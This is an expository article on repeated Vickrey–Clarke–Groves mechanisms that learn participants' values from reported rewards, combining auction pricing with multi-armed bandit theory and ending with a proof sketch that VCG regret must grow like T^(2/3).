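# Repeated mechanisms that learn what their participants value

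## Auctions, values and learning by trial

In economics and computer science, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports about what they want into a decision and a set of payments. In an auction, for example, bidders report what an item is worth to them, and the rule determines who gets it and what each bidder pays. Mechanism design, the field that studies such rules, usually assumes that participants know what each possible result is worth to them, but often they don't. A firm that rents computing power may learn how much a faster service earns it only after using that service for a while, and an advertiser may learn what a spot on a web page is worth only after buying it.

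A mechanism that runs many times can try different assignments, collect the participants' reports afterwards on how each one went, and gradually estimate their values while it continues to allocate and charge. The theory of such mechanisms draws on two older theories, one about prices that make honest reporting safe and the other about finding the best of several options by trying them.

### The VCG mechanism

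A seller runs the mechanism with n agents, each of whom receives an allocation and pays the seller a price. An outcome, written ω, is the full assignment to all agents, and an agent's allocation is the part of the outcome that the agent receives. For example, if three agents want the one item for sale, one outcome is that the first agent gets it, and the second agent's allocation is then nothing.

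Agent i's value, vᵢ(ω), is the average benefit in money that she gets from her allocation under ω. The seller has a value too, v₀(ω), which is usually negative because it stands for the cost of serving everyone. An agent's utility is her value minus the price she pays, and the seller's utility is the payments minus the cost. When we add up all these utilities the payments cancel, since every dollar an agent loses the seller gains. What remains is the welfare:

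V(ω) = v₀(ω) + v₁(ω) + … + vₙ(ω)

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism asks the agents for their values, picks the outcome ω⋆ with the highest welfare, and charges each agent the loss her presence causes the others. To make that exact, let V₋ᵢ(ω) be the welfare with agent i's own value left out. The price, as Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, write it, is then

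pᵢ = (the highest V₋ᵢ(ω) over all outcomes ω) − V₋ᵢ(ω⋆)

The first term is what everyone else could have had if the mechanism had ignored agent i, and the second is what they actually get.

Three agents value one item at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the seller has no cost. Welfare is highest when the first agent gets the item. Without her, the second agent would get it, and the others' total value would be 0.6 instead of zero. She therefore pays 0.6 and keeps a utility of 0.3. The second and third agents pay zero, because the first agent would win with or without either of them. The seller receives 0.6, which adds to the first agent's utility of 0.3 to make the total welfare of 0.9.

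With one item, VCG is the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. According to Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders do best under such a pricing rule by reporting their values truthfully, but economists largely ignored the discovery for a decade.

The small example shows why the rule works. If the first agent bids anything above 0.6, she wins and pays 0.6, because her price depends only on the other bids. If she bids below 0.6, she loses the item and the 0.3 she would have gained from it. The second agent could win by bidding above 0.9, but she would then pay 0.9 for something worth 0.6 to her. If the winner had to pay her own bid instead, the first agent would do well to lower her bid to just above 0.6, if she could guess the second bid, and the seller would no longer learn what the item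 was worth to her.

The general argument is nearly as short. Put the price formula into agent i's utility and it becomes

uᵢ = vᵢ(ω⋆) + V₋ᵢ(ω⋆) − (the highest V₋ᵢ(ω) over all outcomes ω)

Agent i's report cannot change the last term, which depends only on the other agents. It can affect only the first two, which add up to the welfare calculated with her true value. The mechanism picks the outcome that maximises reported welfare, so if she reports her true value, it maximises the same sum she would if she chose the outcome herself. Singh and de Raaij (2026) give this proof in their Harvard lecture notes, *The VCG Mechanism*. The proof does not assume that the other agents are honest, because V₋ᵢ can be calculated from whatever they report. A mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others do.

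The same expression shows that a truthful agent never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away, a property called individual rationality. As long as no agent has a negative value for any outcome, adding agent i can't lower the best achievable welfare, so uᵢ can't be negative.

Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025), another set of lecture notes, lists several well-known defects of VCG. Truthfulness protects against one agent lying alone, but not against agents who lie together. If the second agent in the example agreed to bid 0.2, the winner's price would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, and the two could share the 0.4 saved. An extra bidder can also reduce the seller's revenue. If two items, A and B, are for sale, and Ann wants only the pair, at 0.8, while Beth wants only A, at 1, then Beth wins A and pays 0.8. Now Carol joins, who wants only B, also at 1. The best outcome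 gives A to Beth and B to Carol. The others' welfare would be 1 without Beth and is still 1 with her, so she pays nothing. The same is true of Carol, so revenue falls from 0.8 to zero. A mechanism that imitates VCG perfectly will reproduce this drop in revenue, so a seller who mainly wants revenue may prefer a different target.

Singh and de Raaij report that Facebook, X and Google Ads have all at some point run VCG auctions for advertising positions. An advertiser's value for a position is what a click is worth to her times the click-through rate, which is the probability that a user clicks the advertisement when it is shown. In one of their examples, users see the top three positions with probability 0.2, 0.18 and 0.1 and click every advertisement they see, and four advertisers value a click at 10, 4, 2 and 1. The second advertiser takes the second position. Her presence keeps the third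 advertiser one place lower, who loses (0.18 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.16, and keeps the fourth off the page, who loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. She pays the sum of these losses, 0.26. This price depends on the probabilities, so if they are wrong, the price is wrong and the ranking may be too.

The argument for truthful bidding assumes that agents know their own values. Suppose the first of the three agents has never had the item and mistakenly believes it is worth 0.5 to her. She bids 0.5, the second agent wins, and welfare is 0.6 when it could have been 0.9. The same thing happens each time the auction is repeated, because she can't discover her mistake unless she is given the item at least once.

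### Learning by trial

The multi-armed bandit problem is to decide how often to try an option that currently looks worse. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently on average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has m options and T rounds. In each round, an algorithm picks one option and receives a reward, a noisy number between 0 and 1 whose average depends only on the option. It does not see what rewards the other options would have given.

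Every round thus serves two conflicting purposes. Exploration means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation means using what one has learned so far. An algorithm that only exploits can get stuck, as the auction above did, while one that only explores never uses what it learns.

The usual yardstick is regret, the total shortfall over T rounds against a stated benchmark. Here the benchmark is someone who knew the best option from the start and picked it every time. If μ⋆ is the best option's average reward and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the option picked in round t, then

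regret = T × μ⋆ − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T))

If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, the algorithm never really learns. Regret must grow more slowly than T for the loss per round to shrink towards zero.

The simplest sensible algorithm is explore-then-commit, which tries each of the m options N times, then picks the one with the best average and stays with it. Exploration adds at most m × N to the regret. With high probability, each average is then off by an amount of order √(log T / N), so the chosen option can be worse than the best by about that much in nearly all T rounds. A larger N increases the loss from exploration but reduces the loss from choosing a worse option. The two balance when N is about (T/m)^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3), and Slivkins shows that regret then grows like T^(2/3), ignoring m and the logarithm.

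The weakness of this approach is that it fixes the amount of exploration in advance. An option that has done terribly in its first twenty trials gets the other N − 20 regardless. A better algorithm would let the results decide, and the standard way to do that uses confidence bounds, upper and lower limits that contain the true average with high probability given the data so far. For an option tried n times, the upper bound is

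average so far + √(2 log T / n)

The algorithm computes this for every option and picks the highest. An option can rank highest because it has performed well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and either is a decent reason to pick it. If it then performs poorly, its average falls and its margin of error narrows, and the algorithm switches to another option. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) traces the idea to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985.

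This rule brings regret down to roughly the square root of T. Suppose the confidence bounds hold, and the algorithm picks an option that is worse than the best by a gap Δ. That option's upper bound must be at least as high as the best option's upper bound, which is at least μ⋆. But it can exceed the option's own true average by at most twice the margin of error. So after n picks, Δ is at most 2√(2 log T / n), which means an option that the algorithm has picked many times can't be very bad. Those n picks add n × Δ to the regret, which is at most of order √(n log T). The sum over all m options is largest when they share the rounds equally, so total regret is at most of order √(mT log T).

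No algorithm can do much better than that across all problems. In a hard case, every option yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability (1 + ε)/2. Telling the good option from the rest takes on the order of 1/ε² trials of each, or m/ε² altogether, which uses up all T rounds if ε is about √(m/T). Any algorithm then chooses wrong options in much of the T rounds and loses about ε/2 each time, so its total loss is on the order of √(mT). This is a worst case, in which the gap between the best option and the rest is set to make the problem as hard as possible for the given T. When the gaps are fixed and T keeps growing, the regret of the same upper-confidence rule grows only like log T, though with a multiplier that gets large when the gaps are small.

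Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, which is a loss per round of 0.001 against 0.01. Explore-then-commit has the larger loss, but Kandasamy and colleagues point out that it survives in mechanism design because separating the rounds for learning from the rounds for earning makes it much easier to work out prices and to prove that agents have little reason to lie. Lying is a concern because an agent who reports her own rewards, unlike a slot machine, has a stake in what the mechanism learns about her.

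### Agents who do not know their values

Kandasamy and colleagues' main example is a cloud provider that serves many customers from one cluster of machines. The provider gives each customer a service level, which fixes her share of the resources. Her reward in a given period is the revenue she makes while running at that level, and it varies with traffic, machine failures and other things she can neither control nor predict. Her value for the level is her average reward. VCG would suit this problem well if the customers could bid. A customer whose application needs a lot of memory can share machines with one whose application needs a lot of processing, so choosing the outcome for everyone at once saves money that the provider can pass on. But bidding requires each customer to state a value for every service level, including those she has never used. She can fairly easily report her reward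 after using a level, for instance from the share of queries that finished on time.

Advertising slots are the other standard case. A publisher assigns a few slots among many advertisers. An advertiser's reward from a slot depends on how many people click and then buy, which she can count once the advertisement has run.

There is good evidence that advertisers are this uncertain. In *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets*, Mela, Roos and Sousa (2025) studied a network through which advertisers bought space on websites at fixed prices. Their records covered 8,000 advertisers and 3,200 publishers from the network's start in July 2006 to December 2009. They concentrated on a cluster of 165 politically liberal blogs and news sites with much the same advertisers. A typical purchase in their main sample lasted a week, cost $800 and bought about 821,000 showings, so learning by trial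 was expensive.

At the end of their first week, advertisers were running advertisements on about 6 sites on average, and within the next month that number fell by almost half. Their choice of sites also became more stable. The overlap between the sites an advertiser used in one two-week period and the sites she used in the previous one (shared sites as a fraction of all sites used in either) rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Advertisers dropped the sites that had done badly. For the median advertiser, a click had cost $2.20 more at the sites she abandoned than at those she went back to.

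Shrinking budgets could explain the first of these patterns, but they explain the others poorly. By week 26, nearly a third of purchases were still on sites new to the advertiser, and 35% of repeat advertisers spent more in the second half of their time on the network than in the first. Mela and colleagues found the same narrowing among advertisers who stayed beyond six months, so the departure of unsuccessful advertisers doesn't fully explain it.

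To estimate how wrong the advertisers were at the start, Mela and colleagues fitted a model of buying decisions to 100 advertisers and the 20 largest sites over the first half of 2007, and inferred the click-through rate each advertiser must have expected for her purchases to make sense. The median expectation was 0.177%, about four times the median actual rate of 0.045%. This estimate depends on the model more than the others do, because an advertiser who bought a doubtful site as an experiment would look over-optimistic in a model that leaves experiments out. But there is little sign of such experiments. Experimenters would start with a short run and move to a longer one, yet switches from short to long (1,240) were no more common than switches from long to short (1,266). Adding a bonus for exploration to the model left the estimates essentially unchanged.

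Two further results bear on whether a central party should do the learning. Differences between advertisers accounted for 50.8% of the variation in click-through rates and differences between sites for 9.1%, which leaves 40.1% that depends on the particular pairing of advertiser and site. An advertiser can't infer that part from her results on other sites, nor can a site include it in a price list. Mela and colleagues simulated the effect of the network telling each advertiser how similar advertisements had performed on every site. The median advertiser gained $3,621 over six months, or 18.3%. Perfect information about only the sites she had already chosen was worth much less, $686. Most of the loss therefore came from good sites she had never tried, as bandit theory would predict for people who explore too little. These gains are simulated and come from a small and rather old part of the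 market, so their exact sizes shouldn't be given much weight.

More recent data on a far larger scale support the same conclusion. Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, ran an experiment at Meta with over 200,000 advertisers, withholding advertisements from a small random share of Facebook and Instagram users and comparing sales. Each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue on average. Returns were 22% to 122% higher for advertisers with above-median experience, depending on the measure of experience, and the link held only for advertisers who kept updating their campaigns. This pattern suggests learning, but the experiment randomised who saw the advertisements, not which advertisers had experience, so it can't rule out that the better advertisers simply stayed longer.

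### Who knows what, and who learns

In both of these datasets, the advertisers did their own learning. The mechanism could also do the learning, and what it has to learn depends on what the agents already know. Kandasamy and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which an agent only has to report how each round went, from auctions in which only the click rate is unknown and auctions in which bidders learn their values themselves.

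| Setting | What the agent knows at the start | What nobody knows yet | Who learns, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown values | Not her value for an allocation | Her average reward from each allocation | The mechanism, from the rewards she reports after each round |
| Unknown click rates | Her value per click | The click-through rate of her advertisement | The mechanism, from clicks it records itself |
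| Learning bidders | Not her value for the item | Her average reward from winning | The bidder, from her own past rewards, before she places the next bid |

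## The repeated mechanism and how its shortfall is measured

An agent who doesn't know her values can still report, after each round, how well her allocation worked out. Kandasamy and colleagues based their model of a repeated mechanism on these reports. Such a mechanism can fail in ways that a single VCG auction can't. It may pick the wrong outcome because it hasn't learned enough yet, or pick the right outcome but charge the wrong price, and an agent may mislead it for hundreds of rounds.

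### One round

In round t, things happen in this order:

1. The mechanism picks an outcome ωₜ and sets a price pᵢₜ for each agent i, using what it has learned from earlier rounds.
2. Each agent receives her allocation and experiences a reward Xᵢₜ, a random number whose average is her value vᵢ(ωₜ).
3. She reports a number Yᵢₜ. A truthful agent reports Yᵢₜ = Xᵢₜ, but nobody else sees her reward, so she can report anything.

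The mechanism sets the agent's price before she reports, so a lie can't change what she pays in the same round. It can only benefit her later, by distorting the estimates the mechanism uses to pick future outcomes and prices. Her utility for the round is vᵢ(ωₜ) − pᵢₜ. This uses her value rather than the reward she received, so luck in a single round doesn't count for or against the mechanism.

Kandasamy and colleagues call this participating by rewards. Agents who know their values can participate by bids instead. They submit a value for every allocation once, before the first round, and the mechanism treats those values as exact in every round. Both kinds of agent can take part in the same mechanism.

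When an agent bids, her strategy is just the bid, but when she reports rewards, it is a rule that turns everything she has seen so far (her own allocations, prices, rewards and past reports) into her next report, possibly with some randomness. She can lie in each of the T rounds, rather than only once as in a single auction. She might underreport every reward from a service level she wants to avoid, or accept losses in early rounds to get better terms in later ones.

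For simplicity, the model assumes that values stay fixed for all T rounds, that the seller knows her own costs, and that agents can't influence the noise in their rewards. Without this last assumption, an advertiser could lower her average reward by neglecting her website for a month, and the mechanism would be trying to learn an average that changes and that she partly controls. The model also assumes that the set of possible allocations is finite and that an agent cares only about her own allocation, which keeps the learning problem manageable. If 20 cloud customers can each have one of 5 service levels, there are about 95 trillion outcomes, but the mechanism needs to learn only 100 averages, one for each pair of customer and level. If it can freely give different levels to different customers, it can try all 100 pairs in K = 5 rounds, where K is the number of rounds needed to give every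 agent every allocation once.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) keeps the same forms of participation and the same measures of regret but lets rewards depend on a state that changes within each round and then resets. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) also removes the reset.

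### Welfare, agent and seller regret

The benchmark is a VCG mechanism that knew all the values from the start and ran T times. Let ω⋆ be the outcome it would choose, and let uᵢ⋆ and u₀⋆ be the utilities that agent i and the seller would get from it in each round. Then

welfare regret = T × V(ω⋆) − (V(ω₁) + … + V(ω_T))

agent i's regret = T × uᵢ⋆ − (agent i's total utility over T rounds)

seller's regret = T × u₀⋆ − (the seller's total utility over T rounds)

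The three agents from the earlier example, here called agents 1, 2 and 3, value one item at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Nobody knows these values at first. The mechanism runs for 100 rounds and uses 30 of them for free trials, ten for each agent. The trials correctly identify agent 1 as the one who should have the item, but the estimate of agent 2's value is slightly too low. As a result, the mechanism charges agent 1 a price of 0.55 in each of the remaining 70 rounds, when the VCG price is 0.6.

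| | Total under VCG | Actual total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 10 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.35 = 33.5 | −3.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | −6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | −2 |
| Seller | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 70 × 0.55 = 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Welfare | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 80 | 10 |

All three agents have negative regret, which means that they did better than under VCG, where agents 2 and 3 would never have had the item. Agent 1 missed 20 rounds of the trial period, but the ten free rounds exactly made up for that, so her gain of 3.5 comes entirely from the low price. The seller bears the whole loss of 21.5, of which 30 × 0.6 = 18 comes from the free trials and 3.5 from the low price.

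The agents' regrets add up to −11.5, and together with the seller's 21.5 they make 10, which is the welfare regret. This always holds, because payments cancel in every round, both here and under VCG:

sum of the agents' regrets + seller's regret = welfare regret

So prices only shift regret from one party to another. If the mechanism had charged 0.65 in those 70 rounds, agent 1's regret would have been 3.5 and the seller's 14.5, and the welfare regret would still have been 10.

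### Why the VCG regret is a maximum

Welfare regret on its own therefore can't detect a bad price. A mechanism that gave agent 1 the item in every round and charged her the full 0.9 would have no welfare regret, though she would lose 0.3 per round to the seller. Kandasamy and colleagues combine the measures into one:

VCG regret = the largest of (n × welfare regret, sum of the agents' regrets, seller's regret)

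The maximum detects a price error in either direction. Welfare regret is never negative, so if one side gets more than its VCG total, the other must fall short by at least as much. In the example, the three numbers are 30, −11.5 and 21.5, so the VCG regret is 30.

The factor n looks odd, since nobody in the example lost 30. Kandasamy and colleagues include the welfare term because agents and seller can only share the welfare that the mechanism actually produces, and the factor comes from how VCG prices work. Suppose the mechanism gives the item to agent 2 by mistake but applies the VCG price formula with the true values. Agent 1 gets nothing and pays nothing, so she loses the 0.3 she would have had. Agent 2 pays 0.9 for something worth 0.6 to her. Agent 3 pays 0.3 for nothing. Each of them is 0.3 worse off, which is exactly the welfare lost, because at VCG prices an agent's utility is the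 total welfare minus an amount that the chosen outcome doesn't affect. The agents together lose n times the welfare shortfall, and the seller gains n − 1 times the shortfall. In general,

sum of the agents' regrets = n × welfare regret + price error

seller's regret = −(n − 1) × welfare regret − price error

where the price error is the total amount by which the actual prices exceeded what the formula would have charged for the outcomes the mechanism chose. In the 100 rounds it is −41.5, and all but 3.5 of that is there because the trials were free.

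The factor n affects the size of the VCG regret much more than how fast it grows with T. The welfare regret is the sum of the agents' total regret and the seller's regret, so the larger of these two is at least half the welfare regret. Dropping the welfare term would therefore shrink the VCG regret by at most a factor of 2n, and for a fixed number of agents it would still grow with T at the same rate.

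A small VCG regret doesn't guarantee a fair deal for each agent, because the agents' regret is a sum and one agent's gain can offset another's loss. Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds, with values from 0.2 to 0.9. The regrets of the seller and of the agent with the highest value were fairly large, while the other agents' regrets kept falling further below zero, since they occasionally got the item free in a trial and VCG would have given them nothing. The paper also bounds each agent's regret separately, which helps address this problem. A small VCG regret doesn't guarantee good revenue either. In the earlier two-item auction where VCG collects nothing, a seller without costs who also collected nothing would have a regret of zero.

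### Exact and asymptotic guarantees

Regret describes what happens when everyone is truthful. Whether agents have reason to be truthful, and whether they have reason to take part, are separate matters. Kandasamy and colleagues define an exact and an asymptotic version of each property:

| Property | Exact version | Asymptotic version |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No false strategy ever gives an agent a higher total utility than honesty, whatever the others do | The expected total gain from a false strategy grows more slowly than T, whatever the others do |
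| Individual rationality | A truthful agent's total utility is never below zero, whatever the others do | A truthful agent's expected utility per round is zero or more in the limit, whatever the others do |
| Efficiency | When all agents are truthful, the mechanism always picks the best outcome | When all agents are truthful, the expected welfare regret grows more slowly than T |

The exact versions of truthfulness and individual rationality must hold for every possible realization of the randomness. The asymptotic versions need to hold only on average, because the rewards in early rounds are random and influence every later outcome and price. A weaker form of asymptotic truthfulness, called asymptotic Nash incentive compatibility, requires the gain from lying to grow more slowly than T only when all the other agents are truthful.

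A gain from lying that grows more slowly than T can still become large. If it grows like T^(2/3), it is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 400 after 8,000, so the total quadruples even though the gain per round halves from 0.1 to 0.05. Kandasamy and colleagues argue that agents will be honest when the benefit of lying is negligible, especially if they don't know their own values. That seems reasonable for an agent who must put effort into every false report. It is less convincing for one who can work out a good lie once and then automate it, because she would compare a one-time effort with the growing total. Individual rationality is also judged per round, so a truthful agent may end up with a negative total as long as her loss per round shrinks to zero.

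A mechanism can easily be both exactly truthful and exactly individually rational if welfare doesn't matter. If it ignored all reports and gave the item away at random, it would be perfectly truthful and nobody would lose by taking part, but its welfare regret would grow in proportion to T. Exact efficiency is impossible because there is no way to identify the best outcome before trying any.

*Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-Action Payments* (Shen, Wang and Zuo, 2018) studies auctions in which the winner reports what the item turned out to be worth and only then pays. A short proof shows that no mechanism that charges anything in this setting can be both exactly truthful and exactly individually rational. Individual rationality here requires that the winner never pay more than the item's worth in any single round, so a winner who reports zero must pay zero. The seller could threaten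 to treat her worse in future, but this won't deter a winner who expects no value from any later item. To keep even such a winner honest, the seller has to charge nothing in every round.

This theorem doesn't carry over directly to the model of Kandasamy and colleagues, where the price comes before the report and only the total over all rounds must not be negative. They say they settled on asymptotic versions because exact truthfulness is hard to achieve over many rounds. The usual workaround is to assume that values come from a known probability distribution and to require truthfulness only on average over it, but a seller often has no such distribution. Shen and colleagues also relax truthfulness. They give each buyer a credit account that tracks the gap between what she should have paid on average and what she did pay, and a buyer who keeps under-reporting runs out of credit and stops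 winning. This keeps the total gain from lying to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their buyers, however, already know what an item is worth to them on average, while the agents here have to learn it.

### An earlier mechanism for paying by results

The closest forerunner is the mechanism proposed in *Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2008). Under cost-per-action pricing, an advertiser pays for sales or completed forms instead of clicks. She doesn't have to guess what a click is worth, and fake clicks do less harm. But only she can see whether a sale took place, so she has a reason to hide some sales.

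The mechanism sells one item per round. With a probability that falls over time, it explores by giving the item free to an agent chosen at random. Otherwise it gives the item to the agent with the highest estimated value. The agent who got the item then reports what it was worth, and the mechanism updates its estimates.

Setting the price is the difficult part. If the winner paid the second-highest estimate, the mechanism would overcharge anyone who won only because it had overestimated her value. If it cut her bill after she reported a low value, she would have an incentive to underreport. The mechanism therefore keeps a running bill. Each time an agent wins outside the free trials, it recalculates the total she owes for all her earlier wins outside those trials, and she pays the difference between that total and what she has already paid. For each earlier win, she owes the smaller of the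 current estimate of the best competing value in that round and the estimate of her own value at the time she won.

For example, suppose an agent wins in rounds 40, 41 and 60, and the estimate of her own value stays above 0.8. In round 40 she pays nothing, because she has no earlier wins. In round 41 the best competing estimate is 0.7, so she pays 0.7 for round 40. By round 60, further trials have lowered the competing estimate to 0.6. She now owes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for rounds 40 and 41 and has already paid 0.7, so she pays 0.5, which corrects the earlier overcharge of 0.1.

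When values are constant, an agent's payments under this rule never add up to more than the rewards she has reported. She wins only if her average report is at least as high as every competing estimate at that moment. She therefore pays at most her average report for each earlier win, so her total payment is at most that average multiplied by the number of items she has received, which is the sum of her reports. Shen and colleagues point out that under this rule an advertiser may have to pay in a round that brought her no customer, so it isn't strictly payment by action.

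The argument for honesty is asymptotic and relies on the free items. A truthful agent can count on the profit from them, while her gain from lying can't be much more than the mechanism's accumulated estimation errors. If the mechanism gives away enough items for their value to far exceed those errors, lying adds only a vanishing fraction to her profit. It must also give away few enough that the loss is small compared with total welfare. Nazerzadeh and colleagues show that both conditions can hold together when values are constant and when they drift randomly. Their standard for honesty differs from the one in the table, because they compare the gain from lying with the agent's own truthful profit instead of with T, and they assume that all the other agents are truthful. They acknowledge that free trials encourage agents to sign up under several names, and suggest charging newcomers per click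 until they have a reliable history.

Their theorems establish that the losses become relatively small but give no rates. For constant values, the steps of the proof imply that the lost welfare grows at most roughly like T^(2/3) with the lowest exploration rate the theorems allow. Kandasamy and colleagues note that the theorems also give no lower bound on what a mechanism must lose and don't show how the loss divides between the agents and the seller.

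## Why learning the prices costs more than learning the best outcome

A good bandit algorithm loses only about √T over T rounds, so one might expect a mechanism with honest agents to get about that close to VCG. It can't. Kandasamy and colleagues proved that for any mechanism with two or more agents, all truthful, there are some values that lead to

expected VCG regret ≥ (1/50) × (n − 1)^(4/3) × T^(2/3)

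once T is at least 128n. T^(2/3) is the rate of explore-then-commit, and over a million rounds it is ten times √T. Their own mechanism reaches the T^(2/3) rate, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of agents and allocations, so no proof could raise the exponent any further. The extra loss comes from the prices.

### Prices depend on outcomes the mechanism should avoid

To choose well, a mechanism only has to learn which outcome is best. To charge VCG prices, it also has to learn, for each agent, how well the others could have done without that agent. Leon and Etesami make the same point about auctions in a changing environment, where the seller has to learn n + 1 policies instead of one and needs the additional n only for the prices.

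The best outcome without an agent is usually a poor one when she is there. In the example with one item and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, agent 1 should get the item and pay 0.6, which is agent 2's value. The mechanism can learn that value only by giving the item to agent 2, which lowers welfare by 0.3 each time.

An algorithm that is good at finding the best outcome will therefore be bad at finding the price. By the earlier argument about confidence bounds, the upper-confidence rule picks an option with gap Δ at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. For agent 2, that is at most about 1,230 times in a million rounds, with a total welfare loss of at most about 370. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, the average of 1,230 rewards has a standard error of 0.014. An error of 0.014 in the price in each of a million rounds transfers a total of 14,000 from one side to the other.

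More trials of agent 2 would reduce the price error but cost more welfare. Suppose the mechanism makes m trials of this kind. They cost about m, ignoring constants, and leave an error of about 1/√m in the price. The mechanism then makes that error in each of T rounds, so the total loss is about m + T/√m. With a million rounds:

| Trials, m | Cost of the trials | Price error over all rounds, T/√m | Sum |
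|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The sum is smallest when m is near T^(2/3), and it is then of order T^(2/3) as well.

Correcting old bills doesn't avoid this problem. The running bill of Nazerzadeh and colleagues removes the errors in early prices once better data come in, but the final total still depends on the best estimate available at the end, and m trials can't reduce that estimate's error below about 1/√m.

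Ordinary bandit problems avoid the higher rate because each trial loses less when the difference to be detected is smaller. Detecting that one option is worse than another by Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials, each of which loses only Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. Never detecting the difference loses ΔT. These two losses are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. Finding a price to within δ also takes about 1/δ² trials, but each loses a fixed amount, such as the 0.3 above, however small δ is, so the total loss is of order 1/δ². Leaving the price wrong by δ loses δT. These losses are equal at δ = T^(−1/3), where both are of order T^(2/3).

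### The same trade-off outside auctions

Doctors who run a clinical trial face a version of this problem. They want to give most patients the better treatment, but they also want to measure how much better it is, and for that they need enough patients on the worse one. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, studied how far an experiment can do both. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, extended the analysis to choices made up of several basic actions, such as a set of features that a video platform shows together. They proved that in the worst case

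estimation error × √regret ≥ a constant

whatever the algorithm. Their algorithms explore with a probability that falls like 1/t^α in round t, where α is between 0 and 1/2. Regret then grows like T^(1−α) and the estimation error shrinks like T^(−(1−α)/2), so the product stays constant up to logarithms, and a designer can choose any balance between the two.

A VCG mechanism has less freedom because it must use the estimate as a price. If its welfare regret is R, the inequality suggests a price error of at least about 1/√R per round. The sum of welfare regret and total price error over T rounds, R + T/√R, is again smallest near R = T^(2/3), which is α = 1/3 in Xie and colleagues' notation. At α = 1/2, welfare regret would be only √T, but the price error would add up to T^(3/4), or about 31,600 in a million rounds.

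T^(2/3) is also one of only four possible rates in a broad class of learning problems called partial monitoring games. In each round, the learner picks an action, suffers a loss that it may not see, and gets a signal that may reveal little about that loss. A theorem in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) shows that worst-case regret in these games is zero, about √T, about T^(2/3), or proportional to T. According to *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023), the rate is √T if the learner can get the information it needs from actions that add little regret, and T^(2/3) if it has to take an action that adds a lot. The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a mechanism that can charge any price. Still, a VCG mechanism fits the description of the T^(2/3) games well, because it gets no feedback on its own price error and can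 reduce that error only by choosing outcomes already known to be bad.

### From the trade-off to a proof

The arithmetic so far shows what happens to a mechanism that makes m trials and then charges its best estimate. A lower bound has to cover every mechanism, including ones that nobody has thought of. Kandasamy and colleagues start from the two identities of the previous section:

sum of the agents' regrets = n × welfare regret + price error

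seller's regret = −(n − 1) × welfare regret − price error

A positive price error hurts the agents and a negative one hurts the seller. VCG regret is the largest of three numbers, so it is at least as large as any weighted average of them. Give n × welfare regret a weight of 4/5 and the agents' regret a weight of 1/5, and the average is n × welfare regret plus a fifth of the price error. Give the 1/5 to the seller's regret instead, and the price error comes in with a minus sign, next to at least (2/5) × n × welfare regret. Whichever sign the price error has, then,

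VCG regret ≥ (2/5) × n × welfare regret + (1/5) × |price error|

A mechanism has to keep both terms small, and the rest of the proof constructs a case in which it can't.

The case consists of two problems that look almost the same. With three agents, they have the following values, where δ is zero in the first problem and a small positive number in the second:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Welfare |
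|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 + δ | 1 + 2δ |
| 2 | 1/2 + δ | 0 | 1/2 + δ | 1 + 2δ |
| 3 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 + δ | 0 | 1 + 2δ |

The seller has no costs, and each reward is the value plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. For example, three customers might share a cluster. Outcome 0 serves all three, and each other outcome turns one customer away. The only uncertainty is whether the remaining two would then run slightly faster.

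Outcome 0 is best in both problems, so a mechanism that always chooses it has no welfare regret in either, but the correct prices differ. In the first problem, agents 2 and 3 get a total of 1 under outcome 0 and couldn't get more without agent 1, so she should pay nothing. In the second, they could get 1 + 2δ without her, so she should pay 2δ. Each of the other two agents should also pay 2δ in the second problem, so the correct total is 6δ per round, or n(n − 1)δ with n agents.

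Any prices a mechanism charges imply an estimate of the best welfare achievable without each agent. For agent i, the estimate in a round is i's price plus the value everyone else received in that round. Under VCG prices, this estimate is exact. Let H be the sum of these estimates over all agents, averaged over all rounds. The correct value of H is 3 in the first problem and 3 + 6δ in the second, and the price error is T times the difference between H and its correct value.

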